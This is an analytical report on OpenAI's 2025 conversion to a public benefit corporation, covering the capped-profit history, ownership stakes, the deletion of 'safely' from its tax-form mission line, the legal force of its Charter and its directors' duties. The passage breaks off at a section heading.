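# OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and the legal force of its mission

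## How did OpenAI go from a charity to a company with shareholders?

OpenAI is the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. OpenAI Group PBC (the company), a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, has run the business since 28 October 2025. The charity still exists under a new name, the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation). It appoints the company's directors, and it held about a quarter of the company's shares when the new structure took effect. The transaction that created this structure, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, replaced an older for-profit limited liability company with OpenAI Group PBC and exchanged interests in the old entity for shares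 in the new one.

How far the charity's mission still governs the business depends on a handful of legal terms.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn a great deal of money, but it has no shareholders to pay and must spend what it has on the purpose its founders gave it. If that purpose is charitable, the federal government can exempt the corporation from income tax. The founders state the purpose in the purpose clause of the certificate of incorporation, the founding document they file with a state (Delaware, in OpenAI's case).

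Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for a particular beneficiary or purpose. Directors of an ordinary business owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose and, through it, to the people the charity exists to help.

A charity's beneficiaries mostly can't sue directors who neglect their interests, as stockholders can, so state law gives that job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has some authority because the charity operates and holds assets there, according to the California Department of Justice's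 (2025) agreement with OpenAI.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Balancing the public benefit against other interests is a weaker duty than putting it first, and much of the fight over OpenAI has been about that difference.

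### Donations, then capped profits

A group that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI in late 2015. They were worried about Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind and answered to shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and nonprofit groups, quotes a 2015 email in which Altman proposed that the technology should belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". OpenAI said in its founding announcement that it had no need to generate a financial return. OpenAI (2024) reports that it raised $137 million in cash as a charity, less than a third of it from Musk, and also received cloud-computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

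That was enough for a research lab, but not nearly enough once the lab found that models kept improving as they used more computing power. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3 (2020) took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018). By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, which was more than anyone expected donors to give.

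In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything beyond it went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round, and OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor concerned. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, was not part of that round, and OpenAI said later investors would have different caps (Fortune, 2019). A February 2026 commentary from The Fletcher School at Tufts University gives Microsoft the 100-fold cap, which does not fit what OpenAI said at the time. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.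 OpenAI has never published the full schedule of caps.

Besides capping investors' returns, OpenAI used a separate contract to put its mission ahead of profit. Delaware allows this because it lets the members of a partnership or limited liability company write their own fiduciary duties into its governing agreement, a freedom it largely denies to corporations. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the operating agreement of the later limited liability company, which said that the company's duty to the mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter (a statement OpenAI published in 2018) would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), the contract for an OpenAI investment vehicle, opens with nearly the same words and a warning that it might never make a profit and had no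 obligation to. In 2019 OpenAI printed this notice in big purple boxes at the top of its investors' and employees' paperwork.

The charity's board also controlled the for-profit through OpenAI GP LLC, the for-profit's manager, which the nonprofit wholly owned. The charity's directors therefore had authority over the business itself, not just a vote on who ran it. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

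Altman described another safeguard to Congress in May 2023: "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and investors would not have benefited financially from it, according to Fortune (2024).

### The board crisis and money with a condition

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, take away his board seat and remove Brockman as a director. A majority of the staff threatened to quit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, and Altman was back within days. Over the following months, OpenAI added five independent directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline.

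The staff's motives are still in dispute. The charities that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 thought the staff had been protecting their own stakes in OpenAI's profits; OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for the charge. Either way, the directors had the legal authority to fire Altman but could not run the company without its employees, and undoing their decision required no change to the certificate or the operating agreement.

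The crisis also prompted Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, to start writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to argue that OpenAI no longer operated like a nonprofit. It wanted any for-profit that took control to pay a premium to a wholly separate charity. A precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. In October 2024 Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, estimated the premium for OpenAI at $30 billion or more.

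That same month OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to The Fletcher School's commentary, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted into a more conventional for-profit without caps on profits. In their letter to California, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". By May 2025, $26.6 billion depended on whether OpenAI restructured, according to Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter about the AI industry.

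By the time the nonprofit's board considered whether to restructure, OpenAI had already accepted money on terms that would make it expensive to keep its existing structure.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn the for-profit into a Delaware PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer be in charge, but it would receive shares at a fair valuation, which would make it very rich. It would hire a leadership team and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

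OpenAI said it needed to change its structure to raise more capital. At the scale it now required, it wrote, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. This was true, but in 2019 OpenAI had advertised that restriction as the purpose of the structure.

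Objections came quickly. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags". The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported his worry that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the PBC too much room to become a "normal company". Meta, a competitor, urged California to stop the conversion, arguing that start-ups would otherwise learn to benefit from a charity's tax status until they were ready to make money. Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham. In April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

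Not For Private Gain, an open letter dated 17 April 2025, made the most developed legal argument against the plan. It argued that the charity's purpose is to ensure AGI goes well for humanity, and that building AGI is only one means to that end. Directors who hold control of a leading AI developer for that purpose cannot properly sell it, the letter argued, because no sum of money would serve the purpose as well. It also objected that only shareholders, who have a strong incentive to seek higher returns, could sue the directors running the business under the plan, whereas the two attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the public under the old structure.

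Both attorneys general were looking into the plan by then. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024. On 6 December, before the plan was public, a deputy of California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to OpenAI to ask how it intended to transfer assets that its certificate "irrevocably dedicated" to charity.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, while Jennings's office more bluntly spoke of "prompting". OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would still remove the caps and that everyone would hold ordinary stock.

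The press mostly treated this as a victory for the critics, but the critics were less sure. In their May letter, they pointed out that "control" can mean two different things. The manager of a limited liability company runs it. A controlling shareholder of a corporation elects the directors, can sometimes remove them, and votes on fundamental transactions, but the directors make the decisions, and their legal duties don't depend on who elected them. A nonprofit that went from manager to controlling shareholder could still be said to have control, but it would lose much of its power unless OpenAI gave it additional rights in the new company's certificate of incorporation.

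Some of what they asked for was added to the plan over the next five months. Jennings hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. On 28 October 2025 she issued a Statement of No Objection, Bonta said he would not oppose the plan in court, and OpenAI closed the transaction. Both attorneys general had attached conditions, including special rules for safety decisions. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, consented in return for new terms of its own.

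### Who owns OpenAI now

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Fortune valued at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those figures imply a company worth about $500 billion. All of these holders own the same type of stock and share any gain in proportion to their stakes. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of special shares, not from its 26%.

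The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares later. It will get these shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it will get more of them the further the price is above that threshold. OpenAI describes the possible addition as "significant" but has not published the formula. A person involved in the talks told The Information, in a report cited by Obsolete, that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were valued at $5 trillion. That is ten times the company's value at closing, but the warrant depends on the share price. Because the company has sold many new shares since closing, its total value would have to exceed $5 trillion by some margin before the Foundation received any shares under the warrant.

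In the spring of 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon, most of it contingent on a stock market listing or a technological milestone, and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI said that its early-2026 fundraising lifted the value of the Foundation's stake to over $180 billion. A 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation, which suggests that new shares had diluted the Foundation to somewhere near 21%. That percentage is an inference, because OpenAI still publishes only the October 2025 figures.

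Later dollar figures are higher. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion in September. In November, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the whole company was valued at two and a half times its price at the closing.

OpenAI's nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares (presumably the warrant), which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. The dollar figures come from its 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. Very little of the fortune is cash, and much of it exists on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted when the stake stood at $130 billion. The Foundation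 can spend it only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

### What the charity gave up, and OpenAI's reasons

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the abandoned plan and the final one. In condensed form:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Caps not mentioned | No caps |
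| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; approval rights over safety and security |
| AGI, once built | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | No reservation |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26% (about $130 billion), plus the warrant |

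Whether the charity got a good price depends almost entirely on how large OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI becomes one of the world's biggest companies but falls short of the returns its founders used to talk about, 26% of everything is probably worth more than 2% plus any returns above the caps. The comparison changes if it builds AGI and earns those returns. Obsolete works through a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26% stake would come to about $8 trillion, before dilution and any gain from the warrant. The charity gave up most of its share of the best outcomes for a much better position in the ordinary ones, which is a defensible trade for most investors but an odder one for an organisation founded on the expectation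 that the extreme outcome would happen.

If the later caps really were in single digits, they would have begun to limit investors' returns much sooner than the 100-fold figure suggests, perhaps even without the extreme outcome. OpenAI's valuation rose nearly eightfold between October 2024 and November 2026, though its share price rose by less. Outsiders can't calculate the effect properly without the schedule of caps and the formula for the warrant.

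Altman's stated reason for dropping the caps was that they "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" and no longer did with many strong competitors. This has some force, since a company with rivals is less likely to earn enough to reach the caps. But in that case keeping them would cost investors little, and as Obsolete points out, investors would only bother to fight a cap they thought they might hit.

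In December 2024, OpenAI had written that it now saw the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". A rule that hands everything to the charity when AGI arrives is hard to apply if there is no single moment when AGI arrives. Microsoft's new terms nonetheless treat that moment as identifiable, since an independent panel of experts will verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run through 2032 and now include AGI models. Not For Private Gain called the loss of the charity's claim to AGI "poignant" and conceded that the claim would have been difficult to combine with a stock market listing.

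OpenAI's main argument for restructuring is that it needs more capital to compete. In a May 2025 letter, its lawyers pointed out that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year, and Google had committed to spending $75 billion. They argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI would belong to companies with no charitable mission, and OpenAI's mission would fail however faithfully the old documents protected it. Altman estimated that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions.

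Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment hardly limits fundraising, so the real purpose of the change must be to escape the mandate to benefit humanity. He probably overstates this, since later investors had much lower caps and investors wrote the removal of the caps into their terms. But the charity's structure wasn't the only obstacle to raising money. The October 2025 deal, Fortune reported, lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership with Microsoft. That restriction had nothing to do with the mission.

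About five months after the closing, investors committed $122 billion to a company with ordinary shares and no caps, even though a charity still appointed all its directors. That investment is the best evidence available, and it supports only part of OpenAI's case. Since investors accepted the charity's control, it is hard to argue that the December 2024 plan had to end that control to raise the money.

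## Does deleting "safely" change what OpenAI is bound to do?

On 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring closed, Sam Altman signed a tax form that described the charity's mission more briefly than before. The form was OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990) for 2024. Most US charities file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and the public can read it. In the 2024 form, OpenAI's mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A year earlier, OpenAI had written that it was building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

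Deleting "safely" from the tax form did not change anyone's legal duties. The directors' duties come from other documents, and the most important of these seems to have already had the shorter wording while the tax form still included "safely". The phrase about financial return deserved more attention than it got, because OpenAI dropped it just after a restructuring that made the phrase much less accurate.

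### What OpenAI told the IRS

ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit filings, lists nine of these forms, for 2016 to 2024. Simon Willison, a software developer, traced how the mission line changed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). In condensed form:

| Tax year | Goal | Words about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
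| 2018, 2019 | Same goal, but no promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | Same |
| 2020 | Same goal, without "as a whole" | Same |
| 2021 | To "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022, 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "safely", plus the 2021 words |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None |

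2024 was the first year in which OpenAI's mission line didn't mention safety at all. All eight previous filings included the adjective "safe", but only two included "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported for Fortune that "safely" had been in every previous filing, though the same article prints the wordings. (They also show six versions, which makes five changes.) The removal of any mention of safety is a more accurate criticism than the one in the headlines, and arguably a more serious one.

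Two other commitments had also been in all eight lines: freedom from any need to generate a financial return, and the aim of spreading AI's benefits as "widely and evenly" as possible. Hardly anyone noticed when the second disappeared. "All of humanity" partly overlaps with it, but a benefit can reach everyone and still be spread very unevenly.

The shorter wording predates 2025 and is close to the first line of the 2018 OpenAI Charter. In its Form 990 for 2018, which Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces, OpenAI described the Charter as the principles it used to carry out its mission. But on the same form it gave the old goal of advancing "digital intelligence", and it kept various older wordings on its tax forms through the 2023 return.

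Gioino also quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". That passage comes from the restructuring plan of December 2024, so it can't be about the form OpenAI filed eleven months later. OpenAI was describing a change it had made years before.

The form covers 2024, when the old structure was still in place, but OpenAI completed it after the restructuring and filed it under the charity's new name. So although the financial figures are for 2024, the mission line is better read as OpenAI's description of itself in November 2025.

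The line has little effect in tax law. A charity qualifies for exemption if its founding document limits it to purposes such as charity, education or science and it operates for those purposes. OpenAI received its exemption in November 2016. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI had told the IRS in its application that its goal was to "advance digital intelligence", the same words it later used on its first Form 990.

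Willison writes that the mission line has "actual legal weight", because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission. He is partly right, since Altman signed the form under penalty of perjury, and a charity that described an ordinary business as its mission would invite questions. But a charity can replace one charitable aim with another and keep its exemption, and an aim doesn't have to mention safety to be charitable.

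### The words that bind the Foundation

The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. The original purpose clause, from December 2015, is in the papers OpenAI sent to California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). It defined the charity's specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to" artificial intelligence. It added that the technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI would seek to make it open source "when applicable". The clause does not mention safety, so safety was not part of the purpose that bound OpenAI, although OpenAI wrote on the registration form itself that it wanted to help the world build safe AI.

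OpenAI later rewrote the clause. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring in April 2025, quotes the charity's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI put exactly these words on its tax form seven months later.

The tax form also helps date the rewrite of the purpose clause. Charities must disclose on Form 990 any significant changes to their governing documents since the previous return. OpenAI answered yes for 2024, and the only change it listed was its new name. If that answer is complete, the purpose clause already had its present wording on 13 November 2024, when Altman signed the previous return with "safely" in it. For at least a year, then, the mission OpenAI reported to the IRS differed from the one in its certificate, until the November 2025 edit brought the form into line.

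It is less clear whether the full clause mentions safety after the words that the open letter quotes. California's agreement with OpenAI refers to the mission "as currently codified" in the certificate but doesn't quote it. The Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The office was probably paraphrasing further language in the current certificate, because the 2015 clause already paired "development and distribution", but it could have been adding its own interpretation.

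Including "safely" in the clause would make some difference in a dispute, because the word limits how OpenAI may pursue the benefit. If the purpose is only that AGI should benefit humanity, safety still counts, since a catastrophe would not benefit humanity, but only as one consideration among several. Directors could then defend a risky release by arguing that the expected benefits were large enough. That defence would be harder to make if the certificate expressly required safe development.

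To change the clause, the Foundation's directors propose an amendment to the certificate, approve it, and file it with Delaware. Amendments need the approval of the Foundation's members, who also elect the directors, but the directors are the only members.

Tax law and state charity law limit how the directors can change OpenAI's purpose. A new purpose has to be charitable, or the tax exemption is at risk. The 2015 certificate "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its stated purposes, and state charity law generally doesn't let directors undo such a commitment by amending the document. Assets that a charity received for one purpose usually stay tied to it unless a court approves another, with the attorney general taking part. This is one reason the wording matters more in a certificate than on a tax form. The current clause is also so broad that the directors have little reason to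 change it.

### Six statements of one mission

OpenAI states its mission in at least six places. The table ranks them by legal force.

| Text | Who can change it | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's purpose clause | The Foundation's directors, within the limits of charity law | An attorney general can sue the directors, and a court can stop acts outside the purpose |
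| Article III of the company's certificate | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | Shareholders can sue, but on most matters directors only have to balance the mission against other interests |
| The restructuring agreements with California and Delaware | OpenAI and the state concerned, acting together | The state can go to court |
| The OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | Nothing directly, though a state could treat it as a breach of the agreements |
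| The Form 990 mission line | OpenAI, every year | Penalties if the statement is knowingly false, and possibly questions from the IRS |
| OpenAI's websites, including the principles it published in April 2026 | OpenAI, at any time | Nothing under the mission itself, though misleading customers or investors can be illegal |

The purpose clause governs everything the Foundation does, including how it uses its power over the company. Not For Private Gain relied on the clause in its April 2025 letter, arguing that giving up control of the business would be "contrary to the Certificate" and therefore beyond the charity's legal powers.

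The restructuring agreements rank third because they cover a limited list of promises, but they are the hardest of the six for OpenAI to change. Although the Foundation's directors can vote to amend their own certificate, both sides must consent in writing to end the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Both states made it a condition that the company and the Foundation have the same mission. This was a real concession, because the December 2024 plan had not committed OpenAI to making the charitable mission the company's stated public benefit. According to Not For Private Gain, it wasn't even clear the nonprofit would keep the mission.

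Article III of the company's certificate now sets out the mission as its public benefit. Delaware accepted the certificate on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, an incorporation service's account. The company can't amend Article III without the Foundation's written approval while the Foundation holds its special Class N shares.

The agreement requires the Foundation to notify California before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but not before it changes its own purpose clause. This gap is probably small. If the Foundation rewrote its clause, the two missions would no longer match, and OpenAI would have to change the company's mission too, which does require notice.

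The two boards share a mission but have different duties. The Foundation's directors must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". On most questions, the company's directors must weigh the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. Changing the mission's wording would affect both boards, but it would matter more for the Foundation, whose directors have no other interests to weigh against the mission.

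### The promise to stop competing

The Charter groups its principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Its most unusual promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's stated reason was that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

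No ordinary company would promise this, and it is doubtful that the promise binds OpenAI. Not For Private Gain treats the promise as important but acknowledges that it could legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it isn't.

That leaves the agreements with the states. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", and Delaware announced that the company would be "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the mission. The California agreement is weaker. It obliges the company to publish the Charter, described there as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". If OpenAI openly repudiated the Charter, either state could argue that it had broken its commitments. A claim that OpenAI had failed to stop competing with a rival and assist it would be much harder to win, because the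 Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether the rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to AGI.

OpenAI may also be free to edit the Charter. The California agreement cites the Charter by its web address and doesn't attach a copy, so it is unclear whether the company promised to follow the Charter as it stood in October 2025 or whatever OpenAI publishes at that address. Amending the Charter also isn't on California's list of changes that require notice, so OpenAI might be able to revise it quietly without breaching any obligation, though doing so would look bad.

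The promise probably constrains the Foundation's directors most, though only indirectly. They must further the mission, and the Charter is OpenAI's fullest public account of what the mission means. *Not For Private Gain* uses the Charter to argue that OpenAI exists to make sure AGI is safe and benefits everyone, whoever builds it, and that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. A director who ignored the Charter when a rival met its conditions would at least have to explain why.

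Helping a rival could destroy much of the value of the company's shares, which its directors normally have to consider. They could disregard that loss only if the decision counted as a safety and security issue, where the company's certificate requires them to consider the mission alone. There is a good case that it would count, since OpenAI gave safety as the reason for the promise. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to keep it.

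### What the deletion is worth as evidence

In February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, wrote about OpenAI's new mission line. He argues that charities use their public tax forms to signal what they stand for (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). OpenAI removed both "safely" and the phrase about financial return as it became a more conventional business. It was facing lawsuits over deaths and psychological harm that the plaintiffs blamed on its products, and it had reportedly disbanded its "mission alignment" team. Ebrahim concludes that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI is putting profit ahead of product safety.

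Ebrahim also argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, since neither entity's mission explicitly mentions it. He acknowledges that the agreements with the states contain safety conditions and that OpenAI still talks about safety on its website. But he ends by accusing the board of abandoning its "mission of safety" and the two attorneys general of letting that happen.

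The legal point is the weaker part of his case. The tax form never made the boards accountable. The original purpose clause didn't mention safety either, and the current one may well do so, if Delaware's description is a fair paraphrase. The attorneys general could have insisted on putting "safely" into both certificates, and perhaps they should have. They obtained a separate rule about safety decisions in the company's certificate and a committee of the Foundation's board that can halt the release of a model. These give a regulator far more grounds to act than the word "safely" on a tax form.

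His claim about priorities doesn't depend on any of this, because a statement can reveal an intention without creating a duty. Some of the evidence supports him. The board's audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, reviewed and approved the return, and every director received a copy before OpenAI filed it, so the new line was not a clerical slip. OpenAI could also have included a sentence about safety, as it had every year before, and an organisation anxious to be known for safety would probably have done so.

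But the details fit better with a routine explanation, that OpenAI was making its documents consistent. On 27 October 2025 it agreed with California that the company and the charity would share the mission stated in the charity's certificate. Three weeks later it used the certificate's words on its tax form, as a careful lawyer would have advised. The same form later refers to the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", which would be odd if OpenAI had wanted to stop promising safety. The deletion shows that OpenAI was willing to lose the word, but it is weak evidence that its priorities had changed or that it wanted to be rid of the obligation.

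An earlier edit is better evidence of changing priorities than the deletion of "safely". In its return for 2022, OpenAI wrote that all its related organisations were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and that they did so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the return for 2023, it kept the statement that they were legally bound but dropped both quoted phrases. Altman signed that return in November 2024, a month after OpenAI had accepted $6.6 billion from investors who wanted a different structure. The old structure was still in place, so OpenAI had no new legal documents to match. One trimmed sentence doesn't prove much, though, and OpenAI may simply have been shortening a long form.

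Of the deleted words, only "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" correspond to a change in the law governing OpenAI. The for-profit's old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Since 28 October 2025, the company's directors have had to put the mission first only in decisions about safety and security, as Not For Private Gain found when it compared the two structures. That exception covers safety, the subject whose disappearance from the form caused the alarm. The directors may weigh shareholders' returns against the mission in all other decisions, from pricing to lobbying.

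## Whom must the nonprofit's directors serve?

The Foundation's directors must serve the mission and, through it, the public. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman explaining in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole".

The Foundation has strong powers to act on that duty, since it chooses every director of the company and can dismiss any of them. The weak point is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, where they owe duties to a business in which other investors own more than three-quarters of the stock.

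### What Delaware asks of a charity's directors

Directors of every Delaware corporation owe it duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves properly before they decide, and they must put the corporation's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. For a charity's directors, loyalty means putting its purpose first. OpenAI's certificate also rules out working for "the private gain of any person".

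The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family's charitable foundation. The state's Supreme Court held charity directors to the rules for business corporations, which are more forgiving than trust law. A court can usually undo a trustee's deal with the trust if the trustee had a personal interest in it, even if the price was fair. A director with the same interest can defend the deal by showing that it was fair, or that informed directors with no stake in it approved it. But the court added that charity directors have a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets, and that an action that plainly threatens either is beyond the corporation's powers. Not For Private Gain relied on this test to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit could not lawfully give up control.

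The test leaves directors a lot of room. Judges won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on proper information, so a director who studied the evidence and concluded that releasing a model quickly would help humanity is unlikely to be held liable, even if the conclusion was wrong. A director who voted for the same release to raise the share price, without asking whether it served the mission, would have breached the duty of loyalty, though an outsider would see the same vote in both cases.

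In paragraph 5 of its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promises that the directors will fulfill this duty, which they owe to the Foundation, the mission and the public. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) noticed in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the paragraph lacks the word "exclusively". The omission probably matters little, because the paragraph ties the duties to Delaware law, under which a charity's directors have no other beneficiary. But it does leave the directors free to treat the company's commercial success as a means to the mission.

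### 26% of the stock, all of the appointments

The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, not from the 26% of the company it held at the closing. It would still appoint the whole board if it sold nearly all its ordinary stock, and dilution since the closing has not reduced the number of directors it appoints.

The Foundation can also remove directors without waiting for an annual election. OpenAI says that the Foundation can replace them "at any time".

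These powers last only as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and its board can give the stock up. Mowshowitz asks what would happen if Altman wanted that. The directors would have to explain how surrendering control served the mission, and they would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but the agreement doesn't give the state a veto.

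Paragraph 7 of the California agreement lists six actions that the company can't take without the Foundation's written approval:

| Action | What the approval protects |
|---|---|
| Amending the company's corporate governance guidelines | The rules the company's board works under |
| Amending Article III of the certificate | The mission as the company's public benefit |
| Selling the company or its material assets, or any other "Deemed Liquidation Event" (typically a merger or sale of control) | The business itself, without which control of the board is worth little |
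| Issuing more Class N stock | The Foundation's monopoly on appointments |
| Creating or issuing other stock with a vote on electing directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock | The same monopoly |
| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately | The Foundation's remaining special rights |

Most of the list protects the Foundation's position. It gives the Foundation a say in whether the company is sold, but not in its budget, prices, partners or lobbying. The Foundation used to have authority over all of these. It still has power over safety decisions, because its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model.

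The Foundation doesn't appoint the chief executive either. Bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, described the change when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*. Eight of the company's nine directors are now non-employees, so dismissal takes six votes and any three of the eight can block it.

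The two-thirds rule protects a chief executive less than it appears to, because the Foundation can use its Class N stock to replace company directors. If four of the eight directors wanted to remove the chief executive, they would lose the vote on the company's board. But the Foundation's board also has two members who are not company directors: Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If both joined the four, they would have six of the eleven votes. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, the six could replace the company directors who had resisted, and the new board could vote again. This would be drastic, and the staff could resist it as they did in November 2023.

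### What the other shareholders can do

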